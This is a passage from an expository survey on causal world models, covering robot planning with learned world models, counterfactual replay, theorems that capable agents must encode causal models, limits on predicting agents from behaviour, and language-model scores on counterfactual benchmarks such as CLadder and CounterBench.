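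A current example is RoboJEPA, which Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained at Meta on 6,692 hours of actions by 12 kinds of robot. The user gives it a photo of the desired result, and planning works as follows:

1. Encode the current camera images and the goal photo as features.
2. Draw many candidate sequences of actions at random.
3. Use the world model to produce a rollout for each candidate.
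4. Score each rollout by the distance between its final predicted features and those of the goal.
5. Draw new candidates similar to the best ones, and repeat steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. Start carrying out the best sequence, look at the result through the cameras, and plan again.

The search in steps 2 to 5 is called the cross-entropy method. On a real robot arm, the largest version of RoboJEPA, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it somewhere else. It had no extra training for these tasks, but its training data included many recordings of robots picking up and placing objects. Two existing robot policies that follow written instructions succeeded in at most 12% of attempts at lifting but up to 53% of attempts at picking and placing. These results are only loosely comparable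 with RoboJEPA's because the two policies received their goals as text and had extra training on the same type of robot.

A planner can choose the best action using inaccurate predictions, as long as they rank that action first. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) therefore evaluates planners by regret, the expected value of the best action minus that of the chosen one. Suppose two actions would succeed 60% and 50% of the time. If a model predicts 30% and 20%, the planner still picks the better action, so its regret is zero. If a model predicts 60% and 65%, its predictions are more accurate, but the planner picks the worse action and has a regret of 10 percentage points.

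### Testing robots in generated video

Developers also use world models to test a policy without running a robot. The policy selects an action based on generated video, and the world model generates the video that follows. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 for this purpose and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

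The simulator accurately ranked eight versions of a robot policy on familiar tasks. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most, followed by a new background, then extra toys on the table. But its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, so it is better suited to choosing between policies than to deciding whether one is reliable enough to use.

A world model can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about why they fail. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found that a model that agreed on success rates did not necessarily reproduce the kinds of mistakes a policy makes or the conditions under which the policy starts to fail. This was true even of the model that tracked success rates best.

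### Forecasting, simulating and replaying

Suppose a boat heads east for a minute, which on average takes it 100 meters east. This time, a hidden current pushes it off course, and it ends up 100 meters east and 40 meters south of where it started. A world model could help answer three questions about this boat.

- **Forecasting:** where do boats seen at this spot usually go next? The answer averages over the headings that skippers normally choose.
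- **Simulating an action:** where will a boat go if it heads north? The answer is 100 meters north, averaged over the currents it might meet.
- **Replaying the episode:** where would this boat have ended up if it had headed north during that same minute? If the current pushes it equally in either case, the answer is 60 meters north.

Forecasts based on past records can mislead a skipper who is choosing a heading. Skippers who feel a southward current steer against it, so boats that point northeast in the records may tend to travel due east. On the causal ladder, forecasting is seeing, simulating an action is doing, and replaying the episode is imagining.

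Replaying requires the same current in both rollouts. Suppose a video model generates one clip of the boat heading east in a southward current and another of it heading north in a northward current, where it travels 140 meters. Both clips are realistic, but comparing them would attribute an extra 80 meters to the change of heading when they came from the change of current. As *WhatIf* (2026) puts it, even a perfect ordinary world model gives the possible futures of each action separately, without showing which of them belong to the same physical situation.

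If the model generated the first clip, its software can store the random numbers and reuse them for the second, as in the replay method for language models. Ma, Shi and Xu propose this for interactive video in *Twin Rollouts* (2026) but have not yet reported experiments. But the same random numbers produce the same current only if they have the same meaning under both headings. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that ordinary training cannot guarantee this, because relabeling the numbers separately for each action would not change any prediction that the data can test.

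### Correcting a prediction with what happened

*Counterfactual World Models* also gives a simple method for replaying a real episode, where nobody has the random numbers:

replayed outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the new action − prediction for the actual action

The boat's observed outcome was 100 meters east and 40 meters south. Adding the predicted 100 meters north and subtracting the predicted 100 meters east gives 60 meters north. The formula has the same form as the one Pawlowski and colleagues used to edit images, and it needs no extra training.

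It assumes that the hidden disturbance adds the same push whatever the action. This is nearly true of many physical systems over short periods. A boat that turns north may meet a different current, but it does not get far in a short time. The paper proves that the error, as a share of the variation the disturbance causes, scales with the square of the duration, so halving the duration cuts this share to about a quarter.

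The assumption fails if the disturbance changes the effect of the action itself. Suppose a motor normally turns as far as commanded, but a worn one turns only 80 degrees on a command of 100. The worn motor would have turned 40 degrees on a command of 50, but the formula gives 80 + 50 − 100 = 30. The two possible answers for the blood-pressure patient, 38 and 42, differed for the same reason.

The researchers tested the method in simulators, where they could rerun an episode with the same disturbance and a different action. Four of the tests involved a robot hand, a ball on a string, a robot arm and a container of liquid. The table shows how much of the variation in the outcomes of these reruns each method explained.

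| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Assume the outcome would have been the same | 7–44% |
| World model alone | 38–46% |
| True simulator, without the observed outcome | 49–51% |
| World model corrected with the observed outcome | 86–96% |

The true simulator reproduces the physics exactly, but it has no information about which disturbance occurred, so it can only average over the possibilities. An imperfect model that used the observed outcome did much better. When the researchers corrected the model with outcomes from other episodes instead, it explained almost nothing, which confirms that the benefit came from information about the particular disturbance.

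They also had planners look for an action that would have reached a goal in the episode that had just happened. Planners using the corrected model found one in 35–69% of cases, compared with 9–25% for those using the uncorrected model and 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but not the observed outcome.

The method failed where the theory predicts it would. When the disturbance scaled the robot hand's commands, as the worn motor does, the corrected predictions were worse than always guessing the average outcome, while the uncorrected model still explained about 41% of the variation. The method also failed when a robot might or might not touch a block, because a small change in movement could decide whether the block moved. Deciding whether the assumption holds still requires judgment, because ordinary recordings can reveal some violations but can never rule them all out.

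Another test used the observed disturbance to plan the next three actions. This raised success from 4–25% to 11–51% when the same disturbance lasted for the whole episode. It made little difference when a new disturbance occurred at every step, because the observed one no longer applied to the actions being planned.

### Errors that build up

In a long rollout, the model makes each prediction from its own earlier predictions, so its mistakes carry over. Suppose it makes a new error of 1 centimeter at each step. If old errors persist without growing, the total after 10 steps is at most 10 centimeters. If every step also magnifies existing errors by 20%, the total can reach about 26. Contact makes this worse, because a gripper that is 1 centimeter off may miss the object, and everything predicted after that will be wrong.

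Zholus and colleagues ran into this problem when a simulated arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance. They had trained their models on two-step rollouts, and larger models often did no better than smaller ones. When they switched to ten-step rollouts in the last phase of training, prediction errors fell and success on the task rose steadily with training compute. The new training also used sharper images, so the longer rollouts may not explain all of the improvement.

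Planning again after each action also limits the effect of prediction errors, because a real observation replaces the predicted one. This works best if mistakes are reversible, since a new camera image cannot help a robot that has already knocked a glass off the table.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner searches for plans, or sequences of actions, with good predicted results. Some plans score well only because the model overestimates their results. Suppose the model badly overrates one plan in a thousand. A search through 300 plans will usually include none of these, but a search through 9,000 will include about nine, and the planner will rank them above plans that work.

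Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a planner's best plan succeeded by executing it after every round of the search. On one task, steering through a door between two rooms, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the world model predicted that the plans kept improving.

They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Restricting the planner to the range of actions in the training data reduced this failure rate from 52% to 37% on the door task. It did not help on a task with a cube, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

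The model's scores barely differed between failing and working plans, since the search had selected both for their predicted success. Tian and colleagues therefore trained a small separate network to estimate the movement between two successive predicted states. The method penalizes a plan if this estimate disagrees with the planned actions. This raised final success on the door task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time across their tests. On the cube task, it raised success from 70% to 81% even when the robot could replan along the way, so replanning alone had not solved the problem.

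### Learning the wrong cause from recordings

Most recordings of robots show skilled operators choosing actions that suit the scene. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) explains that a model trained on such recordings can predict the usual outcome while ignoring the command. If every recording with a cup in front of the gripper ends with the cup in the air, "cups rise" fits the data as well as "closing the gripper around a cup lets the arm lift it." The two rules predict different outcomes only when the gripper misses. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model's video showed the robot lifting it cleanly.

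In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how often world models predict success for actions that fail. They changed the actions partway through successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip, and ran the new sequences to see which failed. On 484 failures from one set of simulated tasks, a model further trained on its usual data predicted success about 80% of the time. It gave successful and failing actions nearly the same average score.

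Further training on the altered sequences and their real outcomes reduced the false predictions of success to between 30% and 43% in four training runs. In the run with the fewest false predictions of success, the share of successful actions that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%. Measuring only one kind of error can be misleading. On another set of tasks, the models predicted success for 2.5% of failing actions but predicted failure for about 99% of successful ones.

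Adding failures recorded while running a policy was much less effective than adding altered demonstrations. With equal amounts of data, the gap between the average scores of successful and failing actions was 0.014 with the recorded failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. A likely reason is that an ordinary recording shows only one action for each starting situation, so a model can fit it without learning what other actions would do. The altered demonstrations show different actions from the same start.

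*Do-JEPA* (2026) runs a simulator twice from the same saved state, once with an action and once with a reference action, and trains a model to predict the difference between the results. In one experiment, this reduced the error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a model trained on the same data without that objective.

Real robots can rarely return to exactly the same starting state. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need by altering recorded movements, generating video of the result, and rewarding the model when a judge finds no visible mistakes. The judge was trained on human labels of mistakes such as an object rising after a missed grasp. In 160 tests with altered movements, the share of videos with faulty interactions fell from 48% to 6%. The earlier version had already moved the robot's arm almost as accurately as the later one, so a model can follow commands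 well and still get their consequences wrong. However, the judge can only detect outcomes that look impossible, so if a cup could plausibly either tip over or stay upright, it cannot determine which would have happened.

### Deciding which action deserves credit

When a team of agents receives one shared reward, each agent has to learn how much its own action contributed. In 2017, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a method for this called COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients. It compares an agent's action with the agent's other options while the other agents' actions stay the same:

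A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, (b, a_−i))

Here s is the state, a is the list of all agents' actions, and a_−i is that list without agent i's action. Q is a learned estimate of the team's expected future reward. The sum averages this estimate over each action b available to agent i, weighted by the probability that its policy π_i would choose b after the history h_i it has observed. If A_i is positive, training makes agent i's action more likely.

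Suppose each agent has to match a target number, and the team loses points equal to the square of each miss. One agent's target is 3 but it picks 5, which loses 4 points. The other agents' mistakes lose 50, so the team scores −54. Had this agent picked 3, the team would have scored −50. If its policy chooses 3 and 5 equally often, the average score is −52, and the credit for picking 5 is −54 − (−52) = −2. The 50 points lost by the others cancel out because they are in both scores.

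Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controlled each unit and saw only part of the battlefield. COMA performed better on average than similar methods for training several agents, and its best agents were competitive with centralized controllers that saw everything.

COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed but not the random events that may follow, because Q averages over them. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) also holds random events fixed. It compares an episode's total reward with the rewards from replays in which the agent acts differently but the same random events occur.

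One of their tests was the dinosaur game in Google's Chrome browser, where a player jumps over or ducks under obstacles that appear at random. A fresh rollout of "jump" contains new obstacles, so the dinosaur may survive only because a cactus is missing. To keep the obstacles the same, they used a diffusion model, which generates each frame from random noise. They ran it backwards to infer the noise behind the frame that actually appeared, then generated a new frame from that noise with a different action. These replays had about a quarter of the obstacle error of fresh rollouts. Agents trained with replays hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for those trained with fresh rollouts. Results for fresh rollouts varied widely across the 15 training runs, so a few bad runs may explain much of the difference.

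In a single episode, this kind of comparison can favor the wrong action. Suppose the target is 0 and chance adds either 2 or −2 to whatever number the agent picks. Picking 0 loses 4 points either way. Picking 2 loses nothing if chance adds −2, but loses 16 points if chance adds 2. On average, picking 2 loses 8 points and picking 0 loses 4, so an agent that learns from many episodes still learns to pick 0.

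Kim and colleagues prove that, with exact replays, the average update is correct even if the replays come from the wrong causal mechanism, as long as that mechanism gives the right probabilities for each action. The choice of mechanism affects only how much the updates vary, and therefore how quickly the agent learns.

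## Whether capable agents must learn a causal model

The robots in the last section planned with a world model that their designers had trained for that purpose. Many capable systems have no such component. A "model-free" agent learns directly which actions to take in which situations. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behavior needs no internal representation of the world, because the world is its own best model. If he was right, an agent could choose well in many situations without learning what its actions cause.

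Two theorems from Google DeepMind limit how capable an agent can be without learning a causal model. The first covers agents that cope with changes to their environment, and the second covers agents that can reach many different goals. In both cases, a researcher can work out how the environment responds to interventions by observing only the agent's choices under enough different conditions.

### Agents that adapt to changes

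*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies tasks with a single decision. The environment is a set of causally linked variables, some of which the agent may observe, and a utility function scores each decision. Someone intervenes on the environment and tells the agent what changed, and the agent then has to decide well without further training.

A simplified version of their medical example shows how the agent's choices reveal causal effects. A doctor decides whether to give a painkiller to everyone in a ward. Patients may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither, and the doctor has no test for either. The painkiller is worth 4 points to a patient with Y and costs anyone else 1 point, so it is worth giving if more than 20% of the patients have Y. A researcher can find out whether X affects Y in three steps:

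1. Tell the doctor that a treatment has cured everyone in the ward of X, and that another treatment has also cured some of them of Y. Let q be the share who did not get this second treatment.
2. Vary q and note where the doctor's decision changes.
3. Calculate the probability of Y from that switching point.

Let p be the probability that a patient has Y after the cure for X. The share of the ward with Y is then qp, and a perfect doctor switches when qp = 0.2, so p = 0.2/q. A switch at q = 0.5 means that p is 0.4. Suppose the researcher repeats this for a ward where an infection has given everyone X, and the doctor switches at q = 0.25. Then p is 0.8, so X raises the probability of Y from 40% to 80%. The researcher has learned this from the doctor's prescriptions, without examining a single patient. (If the doctor never gives the painkiller, the researcher can mix in patients who certainly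 have Y.)

Richens and Everitt prove that the method works for any number of variables, as long as each has finitely many values. For almost all tasks that meet their assumptions, the best decisions under all such interventions and their mixtures determine the causal graph and its probabilities for every variable that influences the utility, including variables the agent can't observe. "Almost all" means the same as in the causal hierarchy theorem. One exception is a task in which a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average, so it doesn't affect the best decision.

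Real agents make mistakes, so a second version of the theorem allows some regret. If the doctor may lose up to 0.1 points per patient, the decision in the first ward can change at any q from 0.45 to 0.55, so the estimate of p can fall anywhere from 0.36 to 0.44. When the regret is small, the errors in the estimated probabilities grow in proportion to it. The researcher may miss weak causal links but will not infer false ones.

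Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated agents that chose at random whenever both decisions were within the permitted regret. Even when that regret was 30% of the difference in value between the two decisions, the method found the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

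They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these interventions, for any utility that depends on the modeled variables. So for this class of tasks, learning to adapt requires the same information as learning the causal model.

Suppose a system trains on patient records to diagnose a disease from a symptom. The records are equally consistent with the disease causing the symptom and the symptom causing the disease. If a medicine then suppresses the symptom, the disease stays as common as before in the first case but may become rarer in the second. No training method can guarantee good diagnoses after every such change from the records alone. A guarantee also requires experiments, data from changed environments, or an assumption about which causes the other.

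The theorem assumes that the agent does well under interventions on every relevant variable. An agent that copes with only a few kinds of change may know much less. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the variables on which the utility depends. For example, the painkiller earns or loses points but doesn't change who has X or Y. The theorem therefore covers classifying images but not moving objects around a kitchen. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because they used the restriction mainly to simplify the proofs.

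### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, and P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. These transition probabilities stay constant, and the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other.

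A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most d if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − d times the best possible chance. The theorem states that the agent's policy then determines an estimate of each transition probability with

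|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and d = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. If the agent's chance of success can be as low as half the best possible, d is 0.5 and the bound rises to about 0.14. For any failure rate below 1, the bound approaches zero as the depth grows, so even an agent that often fails must have learned accurate probabilities if it keeps to that rate on very long goals.

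The limit is much less informative about rare events. For P = 0.01, with n = 51 and d = 0, it is about 0.02, twice the probability, so an agent could be perfect at every goal of this depth and still treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as impossible.

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent changes its choice. Suppose a robot makes 60% of its throws at a basket from a certain spot. A researcher gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: step left and then make at most k of the next 25 throws, or step right and then make more than k. (The goal specifies the throwing action, so the robot can't miss on purpose.) With k = 14, the chance of making at most k throws is 41%, so the robot should step right. With k = 15, the chance is 58%, so it should step left. The switch at k = 15 gives an estimate of the robot's success rate, 15/25 = 0.6.

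The researcher needs to see only the robot's first step for each value of k, not the throws. Each throw adds two subgoals, returning to the spot to throw and getting the required result, so 25 throws plus the first step give a depth of 51. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick an option that is half as likely to succeed as the better one. The first value of k at which it steps left could be 14, 15 or 16, which gives estimates from 0.56 to 0.64. The error here is well below the theorem's limit.

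A researcher can learn much less from a robot whose goal covers only its next throw. If the robot can throw overhand or underhand, its choice shows which works better but not how well either works. Success rates of 90% and 80% lead to the same choice as 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues prove that a researcher cannot bound any transition probability from an optimal policy for goals about the next state alone. Longer goals reveal more because they let the researcher compare the unknown probability with a known number, k/25, instead of with another unknown probability.

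### Experiments on recovering the model

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents first explored by acting at random, and the researchers then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. The table shows the average error.

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of exploration | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
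|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the probabilities fairly well when the agent's average regret was low. Increasing the goal depth beyond about 50 helped little, probably because the agents' own knowledge then limited the accuracy.

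However, all of these agents planned with a model they had learned while exploring. The experiment confirms that researchers can recover such a model from imperfect behavior, but it doesn't test whether a model-free agent learns the same information.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

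An agent that randomizes can partly hide what it has learned. If its failure rate may be 0.5, it can toss a coin for every k to decide whether to step left or right. It then always has at least half the best chance of success, and we can't learn anything about its throwing from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below 0.5 and looks at which option the agent picks more often. The guarantee is weaker than for an agent that doesn't randomize. For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures beyond the unavoidable ones, the error is at most 0.18 instead of 0.1.

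The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if the agent observes nothing. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the required state as often as the goal demands, and meeting the goal depends on what actually happens, whether or not the agent notices. Its only real decision is the first step, and it needs the right probabilities to choose that well. Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if the agent also had to be quick. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes. When every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal for such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

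Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. The researcher can offer a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. A robot that makes 30% of its throws should prefer three misses in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but prefer one success to four misses in a row (24%). From these two choices, the researcher can infer that its success rate is between 28% and 32%.

### Recovering information from a policy

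Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is true in the sense that a policy good enough to meet the theorem's conditions contains the information in a world model. But the agent need not have a separate internal model or use one to plan, as they acknowledge. For example, a researcher could recover the transition probabilities from a huge table that lists the best next action for every goal and history, even though the table only stores answers that someone else worked out.

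The narrower conclusion still implies that no architecture will produce an agent that reliably reaches long-term goals in an environment if neither the training data nor the assumptions built into the learning method determine how that environment responds to actions. Brooks's agents can use the world in place of a model only if they can keep learning from it as they act.

Evidence that a system uses an internal model has to come from inside the system. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity encoded the positions of the pieces, and when the researchers edited that encoding, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. This is good evidence that the network used a representation of the board, though only in one small, fully specified game.

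The agents in the two theorems also need different amounts of causal knowledge. Suppose a car's state includes both the fuel level and the reading on the gauge. An agent can learn how every action changes the two together, and use that to reach any destination, without learning that the fuel level moves the needle. It needs to know this once someone tampers with the gauge. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

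Neither theorem covers counterfactuals about single cases. In the trial where half the patients recover with or without the drug, the no-effect and mixed-effect models imply the same transition probabilities, so the same policy is optimal for every goal under both. A perfect agent could therefore have no information about whether the drug killed a particular patient. Richens and colleagues note that a world model supports counterfactual reasoning only with additional assumptions about structure.

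### Predicting an agent in a new situation

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict about what an agent will do elsewhere from watching it during testing. They assume that the agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility according to an internal causal model, and they call the probabilities in that model its beliefs. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it.

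In their main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and tries to maximize recoveries. The observer has these data:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| High | 60% | 33% | 33% |

The hospital now wants to use the system for patients who also take a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure normal. The data don't show whether B is the better choice for them, even though it worked better for patients with normal blood pressure. The other 60% of patients may differ in ways that nobody recorded, and it is unknown how they would respond to A or B once the drug had lowered their blood pressure. The system's model could predict that all of them would recover, or none, so its expected recovery rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80% on A, and from 40% to 100% on B.

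Bellot and colleagues construct two models that match all the observations. One predicts recovery rates of 20% on A and 80% on B, so a system using it chooses B. The other predicts 80% on A and 40% on B, so a system using it chooses A. Watching the system treat more patients in the original environment would not help the observer tell which model it has.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of another. This is more likely when the new situation resembles common cases in the old one. If 90% of patients had already had normal blood pressure, with the same recovery rates in that group, A's recovery rate could be at most 55% and B's would be at least 90%, so the observer could be sure that the system would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that their test is exact for interventions of this kind, meaning that if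 it does not rule out a decision, some model consistent with the data makes that decision optimal.

Their other results depend on how much the observer knows about the change and about the agent:

- If the observer and the agent know only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.
- If the agent's beliefs about the original environment may be slightly wrong, the range widens. In the example, B's lead over A could be as low as −40 percentage points when the beliefs are exact. It could be as low as −55 if they may differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 in total variation, a standard measure of distance between distributions.
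- The agent may also have learned to pursue a different measure of health from the one the observer records. If its own measure is positive in at least 90% of the cases where the recorded one is, the guaranteed minimum for B's lead is −64 points. If nothing is known about how the two are related, it is −100, which is no information at all.

These limits are compatible with the theorem about agents that adapt, because Richens and Everitt recover a causal model from behavior under a very large set of interventions, while the observer here has usually seen only one environment. Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent grounded in several environments narrows the range. For safety testing, this favors varying the conditions over collecting more examples under the same ones. The tests also have to change the variables that will differ when people use the system, and developers may not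 know in advance which those are.

Beliefs about counterfactuals are harder still to infer. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if they would have had the same outcome had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex. Bellot and colleagues prove that an agent's behavior in its original environment can never show whether it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense or close to fair. Behavior does narrow down what an agent might believe about harm, but often only loosely. Given the overall recovery rates of 40% on A and 60% on B, the system could believe that choosing B harms nobody, or that it harms 40% of patients, who would have recovered on A.

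## How well language models answer counterfactual questions

An agent's decisions often reveal little about what it believes would have happened otherwise. Researchers can ask a language model directly, and it will nearly always answer fluently, but it is much harder to tell whether it derived the answer from the facts of the case or matched the question to a familiar pattern.

### The causal parrots dispute

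In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* that language models outperformed existing methods on several causal tasks. Given only the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, a model correctly identified which one causes the other in 97% of pairs. Statistical methods, which need measurements of both variables, did worse. On multiple-choice questions about what would have happened in everyday situations, the models answered 92% correctly.

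Matej Zečević and colleagues took the opposite view the same year in *Causal Parrots*. A model may correctly answer that altitude affects temperature because many texts mention it. In that case, they argued, the model is repeating a causal fact and has no causal model of its own with which to work out the consequences of a change.

Language models learn mostly by reading, and text can give them information from the higher rungs of the ladder, as long as the writers were right. The sentence "in a randomized trial, the drug cut deaths by a fifth" reports the result of an intervention. Repair manuals describe what happens when someone replaces a part, and accident reports explain what would have prevented the accident. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore supports the parrots view less than it first seems to. It shows that passive records almost never settle what every action would cause,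 but text is not a passive record of the things it describes.

Zečević and colleagues worry that a model may store causal conclusions without learning how to reach them, and would then fail on a case that nobody has written about. Kıcıman's tests could not rule this out, because they used familiar variables and everyday situations. Later benchmarks therefore use invented cases.

### CLadder and its shortcuts

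*CLadder*, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a program that generates such cases. Each case describes a small causal graph in a few sentences, lists some probabilities and ends with a yes-or-no question. The program also computes the correct answers. The questions cover all three rungs of Pearl's ladder.

Scores have risen quickly. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% of them right and GPT-4 got 71.0%. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% when it could reason at medium length before answering.

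The same researchers then trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs were surface features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities and the presence of words like "increase" or "not". It still got 86.8% right without access to the causal graph.

Many of CLadder's questions can be answered without causal reasoning. A question about the effect of an action often gives the chance of the outcome without the action and with it, say 40% and 70%, and then asks whether the action will increase that chance. Comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" is nearly always enough, although a causal analysis would first have to look for confounders. Other questions are about collider bias, a misleading correlation between two variables that appears when we look only at cases where their shared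 effect occurred. The answer to these depends only on the wording. It is "no" if the question asks whether one variable affects the other, and "yes" if it asks whether it does not.

The overall scores hide large differences between types of question:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an action | 96.8% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
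| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0% | 84.1% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Collider bias | 100% | 73.1% | 69.7% | 94.5% |
| Effect through an intermediate variable | 81.5% | 87.2% | 93.5% | 93.3% |
| Counterfactual under deterministic rules | 48.6% | 72.2% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| All questions | 86.8% | 84.4% | 93.5% | 94.7% |

The questions in the fifth row matter most here because they come closest to asking what would have happened in a single case. The random forest did no better than chance on them, and a second forest, which used a neural network's summary of the whole text, got 51.7%. Both GPT models got more than 93% right with reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 72% without it. The shortcuts that Clarke and colleagues found therefore explain much of the success on CLadder as a whole, but not the success on its counterfactual questions. Models may still have learned subtler patterns from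 the many copies of CLadder online. Another team noticed that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to.

Clarke and colleagues found further grounds for doubt when they deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background, the description of the graph, or both lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The small drop is partly explained by the roughly one quarter of questions that ask only for a plain probability or a correlation, which can be calculated without a graph. But when the researchers also removed probabilities needed to find the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance, so they must have drawn on the wording or on general knowledge about the story.

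Trivial changes in wording could also have large effects on accuracy. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in every run, but got it wrong almost every time after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". On a nearly identical question with different variable names, its accuracy was 8%, but deleting any one of several unimportant words raised it to almost 100%.

### Why the same model scores 50% and 84% on CounterBench

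Chen, Singh and colleagues used invented words in *CounterBench* to try to keep models from relying on general knowledge. Its 1,200 questions describe chains of five to nine events with names like "Kelp" and "Ziklo". Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no".

Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers to these questions and found that every leading model they tested scored close to 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol got 49.3% without reasoning and 52.1% with it. They concluded that the models' success on CLadder does not carry over to a very similar test. Other results with the same benchmark make that conclusion hard to accept:

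| Model | How the question was put | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One-word answer | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | One-word answer | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Separate study | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | Plain question | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | Told to extract the graph and work in steps | 75.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Plain question | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Told to work in steps and check them | 89.9% |

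The separate study, *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026), also reported 85.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A model that gets 84% in one setup and 50% in another has the same ability to reason in both, so the difference comes from the setup. Results from older models also suggest that the setup affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash by 22 points with CoIn, a prompting method that takes the model through abduction, action and prediction and then has it check the chain for contradictions.

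GPT-5.5 also scored 50% when it reasoned before giving its one-word answer, so lack of room to reason cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation, based on the sample questions, is that the answer key treats causal statements more strictly than everyday English does. The simplest questions list a chain of events, each causing the next, and ask whether the last would occur if the first did not. In everyday English, "smoking causes cancer" does not mean that nonsmokers never get cancer, so a careful reader could reply that the last event might still occur. But the answer key comes from deterministic equations, in which an event's listed causes determine whether it happens.

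Other questions describe two events that "together cause" a third, which could mean that both are necessary or that either is enough. Suppose X and V together cause Y, and V has occurred. Without X, Y would not have occurred if both are necessary, but it would have if either is enough. A model that consistently uses the wrong interpretation gets these questions wrong even if it reasons correctly from that interpretation.

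Because half of the correct answers are "yes", a model can also score exactly 50% by giving the same answer every time rather than by guessing. GPT-4o mini did this on four of the five types of question. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's "yes" and "no" answers would show whether it did something similar. Surface cues are a problem here too, since a random forest that used only features of the wording scored 79.1%.

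### Which step goes wrong

Chen and colleagues examined the mistakes models made when told to work in steps. In 12% of cases, the model misread which events cause which. In 86%, it identified the causal relationships correctly but made a mistake in following the consequences through the chain. In the other 2%, it reached the right result and then gave the opposite answer.

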